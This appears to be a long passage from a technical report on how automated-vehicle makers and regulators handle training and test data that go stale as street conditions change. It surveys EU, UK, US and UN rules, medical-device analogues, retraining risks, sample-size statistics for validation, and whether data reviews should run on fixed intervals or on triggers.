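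End-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing the path, could make the checks harder. Japan has asked for a review of how the rules apply to these systems, and lists difficulty in tracing the root cause of an accident among its concerns. If a system has a separate detector, an investigator can find in the log that it labeled an e-scooter rider as a "pedestrian". An end-to-end model may have no such label, so the investigator would have to run experiments to find out whether the unfamiliar vehicle caused the error.

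### Proposals for the next version

The European Commission's October 2026 list of candidate amendments includes leading safety performance indicators and "explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and approval review", so the June texts probably do not spell these out. The adopted rules seem to rely on the manufacturer's safety management to turn a finding into a correction, and on the authority to decide for itself whether the finding affects the approval.

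Linking the approval to monitoring would make coverage decay a reason to review the approval. If the approval rests on a claim about who uses the road, and monitoring shows that the claim is no longer true, the authority would have to review the approval even if nobody had been hurt.

Leading indicators would help only if they measure the right things. To support its proposal, the Commission tested several on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded American drivers between 2010 and 2013. The distance to the vehicle ahead was the best at telling crashes from normal driving. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, it ranked the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, compared with about 83% for time to collision.

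These results show that simple measurements can identify dangerous moments. These measurements are less useful for identifying new dangers. The distance to the vehicle ahead is a poor measure of the danger from a rider who crosses from the side, and the recordings predate rental e-scooters. Time to collision is more promising, but an automated vehicle calculates it from its own perception, so if the vehicle misses a rider completely, it records no conflict. An encounter count has the same limitation.

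GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a related proposal to separate indicators of the vehicle's safety from indicators of how well the company manages safety. The distinction is useful because a company can file every report on time while its dataset goes out of date.

The Netherlands proposes an "AI management system" alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover the data life cycle, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Of the ideas now before the UN groups, this would bring dataset maintenance into vehicle law most directly. It would regulate the manufacturer's procedures but set no technical requirements for the data, so an auditor would check that the manufacturer has a method for keeping its data up to date, but probably not how old the recordings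 are.

Manufacturers may also learn of changes from one another. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If one company's cars are the first to encounter a new kind of delivery robot, sharing that scenario could save other manufacturers months, but the company has little commercial reason to share it unprompted.

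The group responsible for the second phase will first meet in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, with in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR) on the agenda. Its work plan runs to 2028.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to operate a safety management system and to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities. A safety problem again triggers the duty to act, and the manufacturer can choose how to solve it.

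The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out the continuing duty more clearly. A vehicle can be authorised only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that it can drive itself safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. The company responsible for an authorised vehicle must ensure that it continues to satisfy that test. If the arrival of e-scooters means the vehicle can no longer drive safely in an authorised district, the company is in breach even though it has changed nothing. The government can then vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

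The Act also requires the government itself to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, whereas under some other rules officials mainly receive reports. Monitoring lets the government compare several companies' vehicles on the same streets. If all of them start having trouble with cargo bikes, the cause is probably on the street. Much depends on regulations that ministers still have to complete, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. The Act contains no rule on the age of training or test data.

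### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly after something goes wrong. The strongest duty comes from ordinary recall law, which requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and provide a free remedy. Waymo did this with its software for handling school buses and construction zones. It makes little practical difference whether the defect was there from the start or developed as the street changed, because a recall depends on whether the vehicle now poses an unreasonable risk.

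Under a standing order from 2021, NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. In 2026 it asked for permission to collect these reports for another three years, with simpler requirements. NHTSA says the changes reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. Simpler reports could make it harder for outsiders to recognise a pattern, such as repeated trouble with one new kind of vehicle, depending on which details are dropped.

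US federal law imposes no general duty to maintain a safety case or a dataset. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until 31 July 2027. Possible chapters cover safety cases, work zones, data monitoring and continuous safety monitoring after deployment. Monitoring duties would become much stricter if the United States adopted the global technical regulation (GTR) in full, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that many of its provisions don't fit American law. Federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and "at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver" doesn't meet either requirement without a defined way to measure it.

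Changes in traffic law are a particular problem under this system. States and cities write the rules, so the association considers it impractical to regulate a separate software version for each place. It accepts that safety management should include collecting updated traffic rules, but sees this as an operational task that a vehicle standard can't cover.

### Why the EU AI Act barely reaches cars

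The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the kind of monitoring duty that vehicle law lacks. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime and to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include representative data, so a provider would have to consider whether its dataset still reflects current conditions.

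The EU AI Act exempts AI in vehicles from most of its provisions, including Article 72 on post-market monitoring, because the EU already regulates vehicles through type approval. But when the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, Articles 8 to 15. These cover post-market monitoring only indirectly, through Article 9, which makes data from that monitoring part of risk management.

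Article 10, which covers datasets, would be the more useful one to carry over. It requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which the system is used. It doesn't mention time, but a court or regulator could reasonably decide that data collected before e-scooters appeared no longer reflect the behavioural setting of a city street.

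The Act's timetable has little effect on cars, because Article 72 would apply to vehicles only through new rules under type-approval law. Under the original text, the rules for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates by up to 16 and 12 months respectively.

### How medical regulators handle change

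Medical device regulators have developed two useful answers to a similar problem. Software that detects strokes on brain scans may do worse when a hospital buys a new scanner, much as a car's detector may do worse on a new type of van.

A regulator can approve a change before the manufacturer makes it. A 2022 law allows the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can later make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

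A plan for an automated vehicle might specify that when vehicles encounter a new type of road user more than once per 10,000 km, the manufacturer will label 4,000 examples, retrain the detector and release it only if it meets a required score on the new type without getting worse on the old ones. The plan would set the threshold, sample size and pass mark before anybody was under pressure to release a fix.

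Such a plan is harder to write for a change that nobody can specify in advance. The manufacturer of the stroke software can list the scanners it expects to support, and the FDA wants planned modifications to be specific enough to test. A plan for "any new kind of road user" would have to cover both an e-scooter and a walking delivery robot, which may need different sensors, class lists and prediction models. The approach would work better for new car designs, because they resemble one another and arrive on a known date. These plans are also optional, and although they make it cheaper for a manufacturer to renew its data, they don't require it to.

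The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to update a device's clinical evaluation throughout its life, using data collected after it goes on sale. For the higher-risk classes, they must also update a safety report at least once a year. These duties apply even if the device hasn't changed and nobody has complained. Manufacturers must keep checking whether the conclusion of the study that supported the original approval still holds for current patients and practice.

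Vehicle regulators can't copy this directly. Doctors often learn later whether a patient had a stroke, so the manufacturer can compare the software's output with the correct answer. When a car passes an e-scooter rider without incident, there is no such record, and somebody has to label the scene to find out whether the software was correct.

### Do the vehicle rules require new data?

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What obliges the manufacturer to act | Place of new data | Who checks |
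|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Risk above the manufacturer's own criterion | One remedy among several | The manufacturer, or an assessor it hires |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Problems in the field, or a periodic review | Dataset maintenance, with no fixed interval | The same |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An indicator that crosses its threshold | One way to restore a claim | An independent assessor |
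| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period still running | Unreasonable risk | Left to the manufacturer | The approval authority |
| UN GTR No. 26 | Needs national law | Unreasonable risk | Left to the manufacturer | Depends on the country |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | A safety problem in use | Left to the manufacturer | The approval authority |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Not yet fully in force | Failure to keep satisfying the self-driving test | Left to the manufacturer | The government |
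| US recall law | Binding | A safety defect | Left to the manufacturer | NHTSA, mostly afterwards |

Together, the rules for automated driving require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles and correct unreasonable risks. Collecting new data is one way to correct a risk, and narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is another. After the flooded-road incident, narrowing the ODD reduced the risk far sooner than new training data could have.

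European law on speed assistance is an exception because it requires manufacturers to offer map updates at least once a year. Lawmakers could write that duty because each speed limit has an official value that anyone can check the map against. There is no comparable official list of everything a perception system should recognise.

The indirect duty to collect data may still be strong. If the only way to keep driving safely in a city full of e-scooters is to retrain the detector, a duty to correct the risk is in practice a duty to collect new data. A robotaxi company could withdraw from the city instead, but it would lose its business there. A carmaker, by contrast, has already been paid for the vehicles it sold, and restricting a feature may cost it less than developing a new version.

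### The case for an explicit duty

Rules triggered by evidence of risk work poorly when that evidence appears late. Crashes are too rare to provide early evidence, and counts of what a vehicle encounters are unreliable if its software can't recognise it. A duty to sample and label new recordings at fixed intervals applies whether or not the software detects a change.

The sample can be small for a fleet that passes 40 million pedestrians a year. When the risk budget in the example runs out, a fleet that passes two pedestrians per kilometre meets one of the new road users for every 4,000 pedestrians. By the rule of three, a random sample of 12,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one. For the same chance at month 20, when exposure is a fifth as high, the manufacturer would need to sample 60,000. Annotators will miss the new road users, though, if their instructions group everyone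 on a scooter under "pedestrian with object".

An explicit duty is also easier to enforce. If authorities lack the expertise to assess a whole safety case, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation claims, they need something simple to check, such as the date of the most recent test recordings. The date wouldn't prove that the data were good, but a manufacturer whose newest recording was six years old would need to explain why it had nothing more recent.

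Manufacturers also have a legal incentive not to look for gaps. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that safety cases and incident reports could become evidence against manufacturers in American lawsuits. A plaintiff's lawyer could likewise use an internal memo stating that the dataset contains no e-scooters, and a company that doesn't investigate has no such memo. If every manufacturer had to review its dataset's coverage each year, finding gaps would be routine and skipping the review would be a violation.

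Consumer Reports argues that safety claims must remain valid over time. It attributes the risk that they won't to changes in the system, such as software updates and larger operating areas, and doesn't propose a schedule for renewing data. A rule based strictly on this reasoning would require a new safety case after each update but could require none for an unchanged vehicle for a decade. The unchanged vehicle is the most exposed to coverage decay, the growing mismatch between a dataset and current road conditions.

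### The case for judging results

Renewing data at a fixed interval would be wrong for most vehicles most of the time. The date-split studies found no common rate of decay, and roads changed almost ten times as often in Pittsburgh as in Palo Alto. Data collected yearly could arrive eleven months too late for a rental company's launch, and could waste money for a truck that drives only on a quiet motorway.

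New data are useful in the vehicle only after retraining, and each new release can break something that worked, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. A law that forced every manufacturer to retrain its systems each year would create many chances for such failures, including in systems that had no problem.

Manufacturers could meet a duty to update their datasets without improving coverage. A company could drive last year's routes again, apply the old class list and add a million images that contain nothing new. The dataset would be newer and larger, but the detector would still classify an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian. To prevent this, the law would have to specify what the data should contain, and would then need updating as often as the dataset.

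The dataset is also getting harder to define. A driving model may build on a foundation model that another company trained on images from the internet. The carmaker may not know what those images show, and can't renew them. It is therefore better to check whether the finished vehicle can handle an e-scooter than whether the dataset is current. Rules about results allow the carmaker to achieve this with any combination of pretraining, lidar and cautious driving.

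The Alliance for Automotive Innovation adds that heavy documentation requirements can freeze specifications and slow the release of improvements. It complains that "reasonably foreseeable" situations have no defined limit, so manufacturers would face an infinite number of tests. It also wants manufacturers to be allowed to adjust an ODD after certification without repeating the whole process. That request deserves support, because narrowing the ODD is often the fastest way to protect against a change on the street, and manufacturers will hesitate to do it if it takes months of paperwork.

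These objections are strong against a duty to renew training data but much weaker against a duty to renew test data. Testing a vehicle on recent recordings doesn't alter its software, so it can't introduce a new fault. It works for any design, including one built on someone else's foundation model. It also eliminates the frozen test set. European law already makes this distinction for medical devices by requiring new evidence about a device even if the device stays the same.

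A manufacturer could still choose its recordings badly, so the authority would need some control over where they come from, and rare road users would need separate scores. But the manufacturer's duty could simply be to test the vehicle every year on a sample of the past year's traffic in its ODD and report the results by type of road user. A vehicle that still met its targets would need no new training data. If it missed them, the manufacturer could retrain it, add a sensor or take it off those streets.

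## Re-collecting data and re-validating the system

Suppose a manufacturer's count of unusual road users crosses its threshold of one encounter per 10,000 km. In the risk example, this happens 20 months after approval and 14 months before the risk budget runs out. Engineers must identify these road users, and every vehicle must eventually run software that can handle them. The durations in the schedule below are invented.

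| Months after approval | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 | Engineers confirm the alarm and estimate the risk |
| 21 | The manufacturer restricts where or how fast the vehicles drive, if necessary |
| 22 | Engineers revise the class list and the labelling rules |
| 22–27 | Annotators correct old labels and label new recordings |
| 28–29 | Engineers retrain the network |
| 30–32 | Engineers test it on both old and new recordings |
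| 33 | The manufacturer updates the safety case, obtains any approval it needs and releases the software |

The new software arrives one month before the risk budget runs out. But if the monitor detects only a quarter of the e-scooter riders, the alarm comes in month 32 and the software in month 45. For the last eleven months before the software arrives, only the restrictions would keep the risk within the budget.

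### Confirming the alarm and limiting the risk

Engineers start by watching the recordings behind the count, because an alarm can have causes other than a lasting change in traffic. A new version of the tracking software might make ordinary pedestrians appear to jump forward, or a weekend festival might fill one street with scooters. If the change is lasting, engineers can search stored recordings to see how quickly the number of riders has grown. A fleet that drives 20 million km a year would have had about 1,300 encounters with them by month 20.

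That is enough to estimate exposure but not crash risk. If one in 10,000 encounters becomes a conflict, the expected number of conflicts in the recordings is 0.13. Engineers can create more conflicts in simulation by shifting a recorded rider's timing so that the rider's path crosses the car's, then replaying the scene. This shows how often the current software would fail in a conflict. Engineers still have to guess how often encounters become conflicts, and they should guess pessimistically.

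Slowing down can give a car much more time to start braking. In the earlier example of a rider hidden by a parked truck, cutting the car's speed from 10 m/s to 7 m/s (25 km/h) would raise that time from less than 0.7 seconds to nearly 1.6. The European Commission's 2022 regulation lists a temporary cut in maximum speed among the strategies an automated driving system may use. In October 2026, the Commission also proposed an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A missing class could cause such a failure, because every vehicle with the same network would lack that class.

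Keeping automated vehicles away from e-scooters altogether is safer, but then the fleet stops recording the riders that the developer needs for training. To collect that data, someone has to drive a car with the same sensors in the areas the fleet avoids.

### Bosch's search for related gaps

The dataset may have other gaps similar to the one that caused the alarm, such as riders at dusk or two people on one scooter. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, a 2025 paper by Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, mostly Bosch engineers, describes a way to search for these gaps.

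Engineers first describe the ODD as a list of variables with permitted values, such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian. A subgroup *o* has one value for each variable, for example "noon, rainy, 30 m". In every subgroup, the detector's score *s* has to reach a target τ with high probability:

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted chance of falling short.

Five variables with four values each already produce 1,024 subgroups. Moustafa and colleagues reduce the work with n-wise testing, which covers every combination of values for any *n* variables rather than for all five. Here, 16 well-chosen test conditions include every pair of values, and 64 include every triple. Engineers use the larger *n* only where safety depends on it.

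When a detector misses its target on a subgroup, the method distinguishes a data gap from a confirmed performance gap. Suppose the target is to find 90% of riders and the detector finds six out of eight at dusk. A detector that met the target would do that badly about one time in five, so eight riders are too few to judge. This is a data gap, and the engineers need more test examples. If the detector finds only 600 out of 800, the performance gap is confirmed, and the developer has to improve the network. More data won't help where the image is ambiguous, for example because glare hides the rider.

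Moustafa and colleagues propose filling the gaps with synthetic images, first for testing and then for training alongside real images. Their paper presents a concept and reports no experiments. The method also can't find a gap involving e-scooters until somebody adds e-scooters to the ODD description, so it is more useful after an alarm than before one.

### A new class and the old labels

The developer next has to decide which classes to add. A separate class is useful if the vehicle should treat its members differently. E-scooter riders travel at similar speeds to cyclists but don't always take the same paths, which is a good reason to separate them. A broad class such as "person standing on a small powered vehicle" may stay useful longer than "e-scooter rider", because it could also cover the next product of this kind. Parked e-scooters need their own class so that the car doesn't brake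 for them as if they had riders.

Adding a class makes some old labels wrong. If the old recordings contain 400 e-scooter riders labelled "pedestrian", the training program will penalise the network for identifying them correctly. Developers can search for these riders with an open-vocabulary detector or a filter for "pedestrians" moving faster than 3 m/s. Annotators then only have to check the candidates and a random sample of the remaining labels.

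That sample can't prove that every mislabelled rider has been found. Suppose two million pedestrian labels remain, and annotators check 3,000 of them without finding a rider. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the labels are wrong, but almost 2,000 riders could still be mislabelled.

Some labels have to be retired when the law changes. After a change like the one in Wales, an image of an affected street may have an outdated speed limit label, but its labels for pedestrians and cars are still valid, so it makes sense to retire only the outdated labels and keep the recording. Developers should also archive the old labels with their dates, because some changes can be reversed, as happened with face masks.

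### A separate test set

The developer also needs new test recordings, which shouldn't come from the same source as the training data. The recordings that caused the alarm are useful for training, but a test set made from them would leave out the riders that the monitor missed. Test recordings should come from a random sample of the fleet's driving or from people who go out to look for riders.

Before labelling starts, the developer should reserve whole districts and weeks for testing, so that the same commuter doesn't appear in both the training and test sets. If engineers study the failures on a test set and retrain the network to fix them, that set no longer gives an independent estimate of the network's performance, and they need another one for the final test.

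The frozen test set is still useful once annotators have corrected its labels. Engineers can run the new network on it to check whether retraining has damaged performance on familiar road users. They can also run the old network on the new test set to measure how much the change in the street has reduced its performance.

### What retraining can break

A neural network uses many of the same weights to recognise different classes. If a developer trains it further on e-scooters alone, those weights change, and the network can lose its ability to detect trucks because nothing in the training preserves it. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting.

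Incomplete labels make forgetting worse in a detector. If annotators mark only the e-scooters in a new image, the training program treats the cars as background and teaches the network to ignore them. Developers can avoid this by labelling every class in the new images. They can also limit forgetting by mixing old recordings into the training data, which is another reason to keep those recordings.

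About 4,000 labelled riders were enough in Gothenburg, which is a useful guide to how much data a developer might need. But Rasch and Pai's scores cover five classes that don't include cars or trucks, so they don't show whether the detector got worse at detecting those vehicles.

A new version of a network can perform better on average and still introduce new faults, called regressions. Suppose the old network misses 200 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the frozen test set and the new one misses 190. The new network might have found 70 people that the old one missed, but missed 60 that the old one found. If most of those 60 are children, the manufacturer shouldn't release the new network. Engineers can detect this only by comparing the two networks' results for each pedestrian.

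Some of these differences are due to chance, because the result of training depends partly on the random starting point. A developer should therefore retrain several times. The developer also has to use validation data to choose between the resulting networks, because choosing the one with the best test score would make that score too optimistic.

After retraining the detector for e-scooters, engineers need to test the complete driving system, not just the detector, and include situations without any e-scooters. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour, and some cars then stopped for school buses but drove on too early. Testing whether the cars could detect a school bus would probably have missed this fault.

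### Synthetic riders as a stopgap

Developers can generate images of e-scooter riders with a game engine or an AI image model. They can choose the light, distance and clothing, and the labels come with the images. But Moustafa and colleagues warn that training on synthetic images alone may not prepare a network for real ones, and recommend using both.

Artificial examples can also mislead a developer who tests on them. In Lambert and Hays's map experiments, networks scored 11 to 24 points lower on real changes than on falsified maps. The gap may be larger or smaller for e-scooter riders.

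Synthetic riders are most useful in the first months, when real ones are rare, and for near-collisions that nobody can safely stage with a person. They shouldn't replace real riders in the final test, because whoever generates the images decides how riders look and move, and may get this wrong.

### How many encounters are enough?

A developer might want to show that the new software misses fewer than 1% of e-scooter riders. Engineers first have to define a miss, for example as failing to detect a rider in time to brake. The calculation behind the rule of three then gives the number of independent encounters, *n*, needed to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *p*, provided that the software misses nobody:

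n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1%, the result is 299 encounters. For 0.1%, it is 2,995. The test needs more encounters if the software is allowed to miss somebody:

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 1% | Encounters needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 300 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 475 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 630 | About 6,300 |

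The software has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. The developer also has to choose the number of encounters and permitted misses in advance. Otherwise the developer could keep adding encounters until the software passed, and the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

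Video frames don't count as independent encounters. A camera that takes ten frames a second records 50 images of a rider in five seconds, but the rider wears the same coat in the same light throughout. If the network finds the rider in one frame, it will probably find them in the next. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number per encounter, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same encounter. With 300 frames from ten encounters and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 12.

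The test by Apurv and colleagues contained 171 instances of riders, but they came from just 12 encounters. Even if the system had handled all 12 correctly, they could have claimed with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 22% of encounters. Separate encounters can also be too similar to each other. Testing on 300 riders outside one railway station in a sunny week provides little evidence of how the system would perform on a rainy night on the other side of the city.

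Collecting enough encounters takes a long time while e-scooters are rare. The fleet in the example needs about 10 months from approval to meet 300 riders and 27 months to meet 3,000. If the monitor recognises only a quarter of them and nobody searches for the rest, the fleet needs 38 months to collect 3,000, four months after the budget runs out. A fleet ten times as large would collect them much sooner. Sharing recordings between manufacturers would also help, although differences between their cameras would make the recordings less useful.

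Most of these encounters are easy, so they provide little evidence about conflicts. Engineers would need to observe 29 conflicts without a failure to show that the vehicle fails in fewer than one in ten. On average, the fleet would encounter fewer than one conflict before the budget runs out. Engineers therefore have to stage conflicts on a test track with a dummy, or simulate them.

IAMTS and CITA's *Assuring Regulatory Compliance of Connected and Automated Vehicles during their Operational Lifetime* (2023), a white paper from two vehicle-testing associations, notes that valid statistical proof of performance in real operation isn't possible before launch. A manufacturer can limit the consequences of undetected faults by updating 5% of the fleet first. Common faults should show up quickly, but rare faults involving e-scooter riders may not, because at the exposure rate in month 33, those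 vehicles would meet only about 450 riders a year.

### Recording assumptions in the safety case

The new test results are valid only for streets like those in the test. The safety case should therefore record what the manufacturer assumed about the street, when it last checked, and what would make it check again. Some invented entries might look like this:

| Assumption | Latest evidence | Trigger for an early review | Regular review |
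|---|---|---|---|
| People travel on foot or by bicycle, wheelchair or e-scooter | Random sample of 60,000 people, June 2028 | Any other kind of traveller more than once per 10,000 km | Yearly |
| At most 1% of e-scooter riders exceed 25 km/h | Speeds of 2,000 riders, May 2028 | More than 1% do so in any month, or the legal limit changes | Yearly |
| The speed limit on streets without signs is 30 mph | Official notice, checked 1 June 2028 | The government announces a change | Monthly |

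*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for individual AI components. Engineers would write down a component's assumptions, including those about its ODD and distribution shift, along with the properties its output should have. They would keep versions of this document alongside the model, training data and evidence from use. If an assumption later failed, they could trace which models and claims depended on it.

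*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for the US Defense Department in which confidence in a system depends on continued work to maintain it. It proposes a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system and whenever somebody identifies a possible unanticipated risk. If vehicle regulators adopted this principle, a manufacturer couldn't rely on a safety case whose review was overdue, even if its vehicles had never crashed.

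European law already has a limited version of this for automated parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires the operating manual to address changes to the ODD and to include a process for assessing planned ones. That process works well for a planned change such as a new ramp in a car park, but the arrival of a new kind of road user is unplanned. The regulation's collision tests may stay relevant for longer, because they use the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect, whatever its class.

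The safety case should also state the date of its comparison with human drivers. The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. When e-scooters arrive, human drivers will probably crash more often too, so an old human crash rate would no longer be the right benchmark.

### Approving the update

A retrained network counts as a software update under UN Regulation No. 156 even if only its parameters have changed and not its code, because the regulation's definition of software includes digital data (UN, 2021).

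UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing how an update affects a vehicle's approval. They must consider whether the approval documents need changes, whether existing test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether any change to its functions affects the approval. They must also record the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

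An update that affects the approval may require an extension or a new approval. Zastrow (2021), in slides from the carmaker Stellantis, also called for harmonised national laws to allow such updates on cars already registered. A slightly better pedestrian detector might not affect the approval, but a new object class that changes when the car gives way probably would.

An authority also has to certify the manufacturer's update process. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check compliance at any time, according to the UN. If the certificate expires, existing vehicle approvals remain valid. The EU has added the regulation to its requirements for approving whole vehicles, according to EUR-Lex.

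Each approved system can have a software identification number, which inspectors can use to check whether a car's software matches its approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* explains that an amended version of the regulation requires these numbers for updates to registered vehicles. There must be one for every approval that the manufacturer assesses, unless it plans no updates for that system. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles define a separate number for the driving system.

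Older cars may need different software from new ones. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to let manufacturers apply for separate approvals when the rules change or new cars get different hardware. The plan would avoid duplicate tests where possible, and could make it easier to fix an older car without treating it as if it had the latest sensors.

When a vehicle's software changes, the update rules require the manufacturer to consider whether its test results still cover the vehicle. A change in the street alone doesn't trigger this check, because there is no software update. Regulation No. 185 should help once it is in force, since its safety case and monitoring duties also apply between updates.

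American manufacturers can release a fix sooner because they certify their own vehicles. But a quick fix may need more testing, as Waymo's first school-bus update apparently did. Requiring approval delays a fix, which is worthwhile only if the authority runs tests that could reveal this kind of problem.

### Vehicles that can no longer get updates

Some vehicles will still be on the road after updates stop. A vehicle's computer may be too slow for the new network, its cameras may not show a distant e-scooter clearly enough, or its manufacturer may have gone out of business. Even if an update is technically possible, it becomes harder to justify as the number of vehicles falls. Suppose collecting data and testing software for one car model costs $5 million a year. That is $10 per car when 500,000 are on the road, but $500 per car when only 10,000 remain.

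The smaller fleet also records less data, and newer cars may record with different cameras. The old cars are no less dangerous to e-scooter riders.

The 14-year maintenance duty in European law covers speed assistance, not automated driving. Regulation No. 156 requires approval documents to remain available for at least ten years after production ends, but this requirement does not cover producing updates. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles concern safety throughout the system's lifetime, defined as the time it is available on the vehicle, so a manufacturer could presumably end that lifetime by withdrawing the function.

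Withdrawing automated driving removes the danger but may be costly for owners. They can still drive a car that has a steering wheel, though they may have paid thousands for the automation. A vehicle without a steering wheel becomes useless. Narrowing the ODD could be a compromise, for example by allowing automated driving only on motorways, where e-scooters are rare.

The manufacturer should pay most of this cost during a support period stated at the time of sale. It chose the hardware, knows what updates will cost and can include that cost in the price. After the support period, owners could pay for further support or lose the function. Without such an arrangement, the manufacturer and the owner both save money by leaving outdated software in use, while other people on the street bear the risk.

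A manufacturer can't remotely switch off the automated function in a car that no longer connects to its network. A safer design would give the function an expiry date, which the manufacturer extends after each successful review. If no extension arrives, the car finishes its trip and the function then stays off. Inspectors could also compare the software number with a list of supported versions. They wouldn't need to assess the software, but somebody would have to keep the list up to date.

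### Fixed intervals or triggers?

A manufacturer can review its data on fixed dates or wait for a trigger, such as the number of encounters rising above a threshold. The table compares the two approaches for the fleet in the example. In the yearly review, annotators look for unfamiliar kinds of road user in a random sample of 60,000 people near the road.

| Change | Yearly review | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
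| E-scooters double every six months, and the monitor recognises them all | 70% chance of one in the sample at month 12, 99% at month 24 | Month 20 |
| The same growth, but the monitor recognises a quarter | The same | Month 32 |
| The same growth, but the monitor recognises none | The same | Never |
| A rental company launches thousands of e-scooters a month after the review | Up to 11 months later | Within days, if the monitor recognises them |
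| A new speed limit applies to an unchanged street | Up to a year later, if the review includes traffic law | On announcement, if somebody watches for legal notices |

The yearly review works even when the monitor fails, but it is slow to detect sudden changes. It can also miss a change if the sample is too small. A sample of 12,000 people has a 21% chance of including an e-scooter rider at month 12 and a 62% chance at month 24. A trigger is faster, but it works only for changes that somebody expected and that the monitor can recognise.

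A trigger also has to lead to action. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how organisations apply responsible-AI principles in working systems. They found that existing methods rarely connect monitoring signals with a responsible person, records of the model's history and evidence of compliance. For example, an e-scooter count could cross its threshold without anyone having the authority to restrict the automated vehicles or order new data.

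Kapusta and colleagues combine regular reviews with triggers. Vehicle manufacturers should do the same, and retrain only when a yearly test or a trigger reveals a problem. This combination can still miss a new kind of road user if annotators have to choose from the old class list. The annotation instructions should include a "something else" label, and an engineer should review everything given that label.
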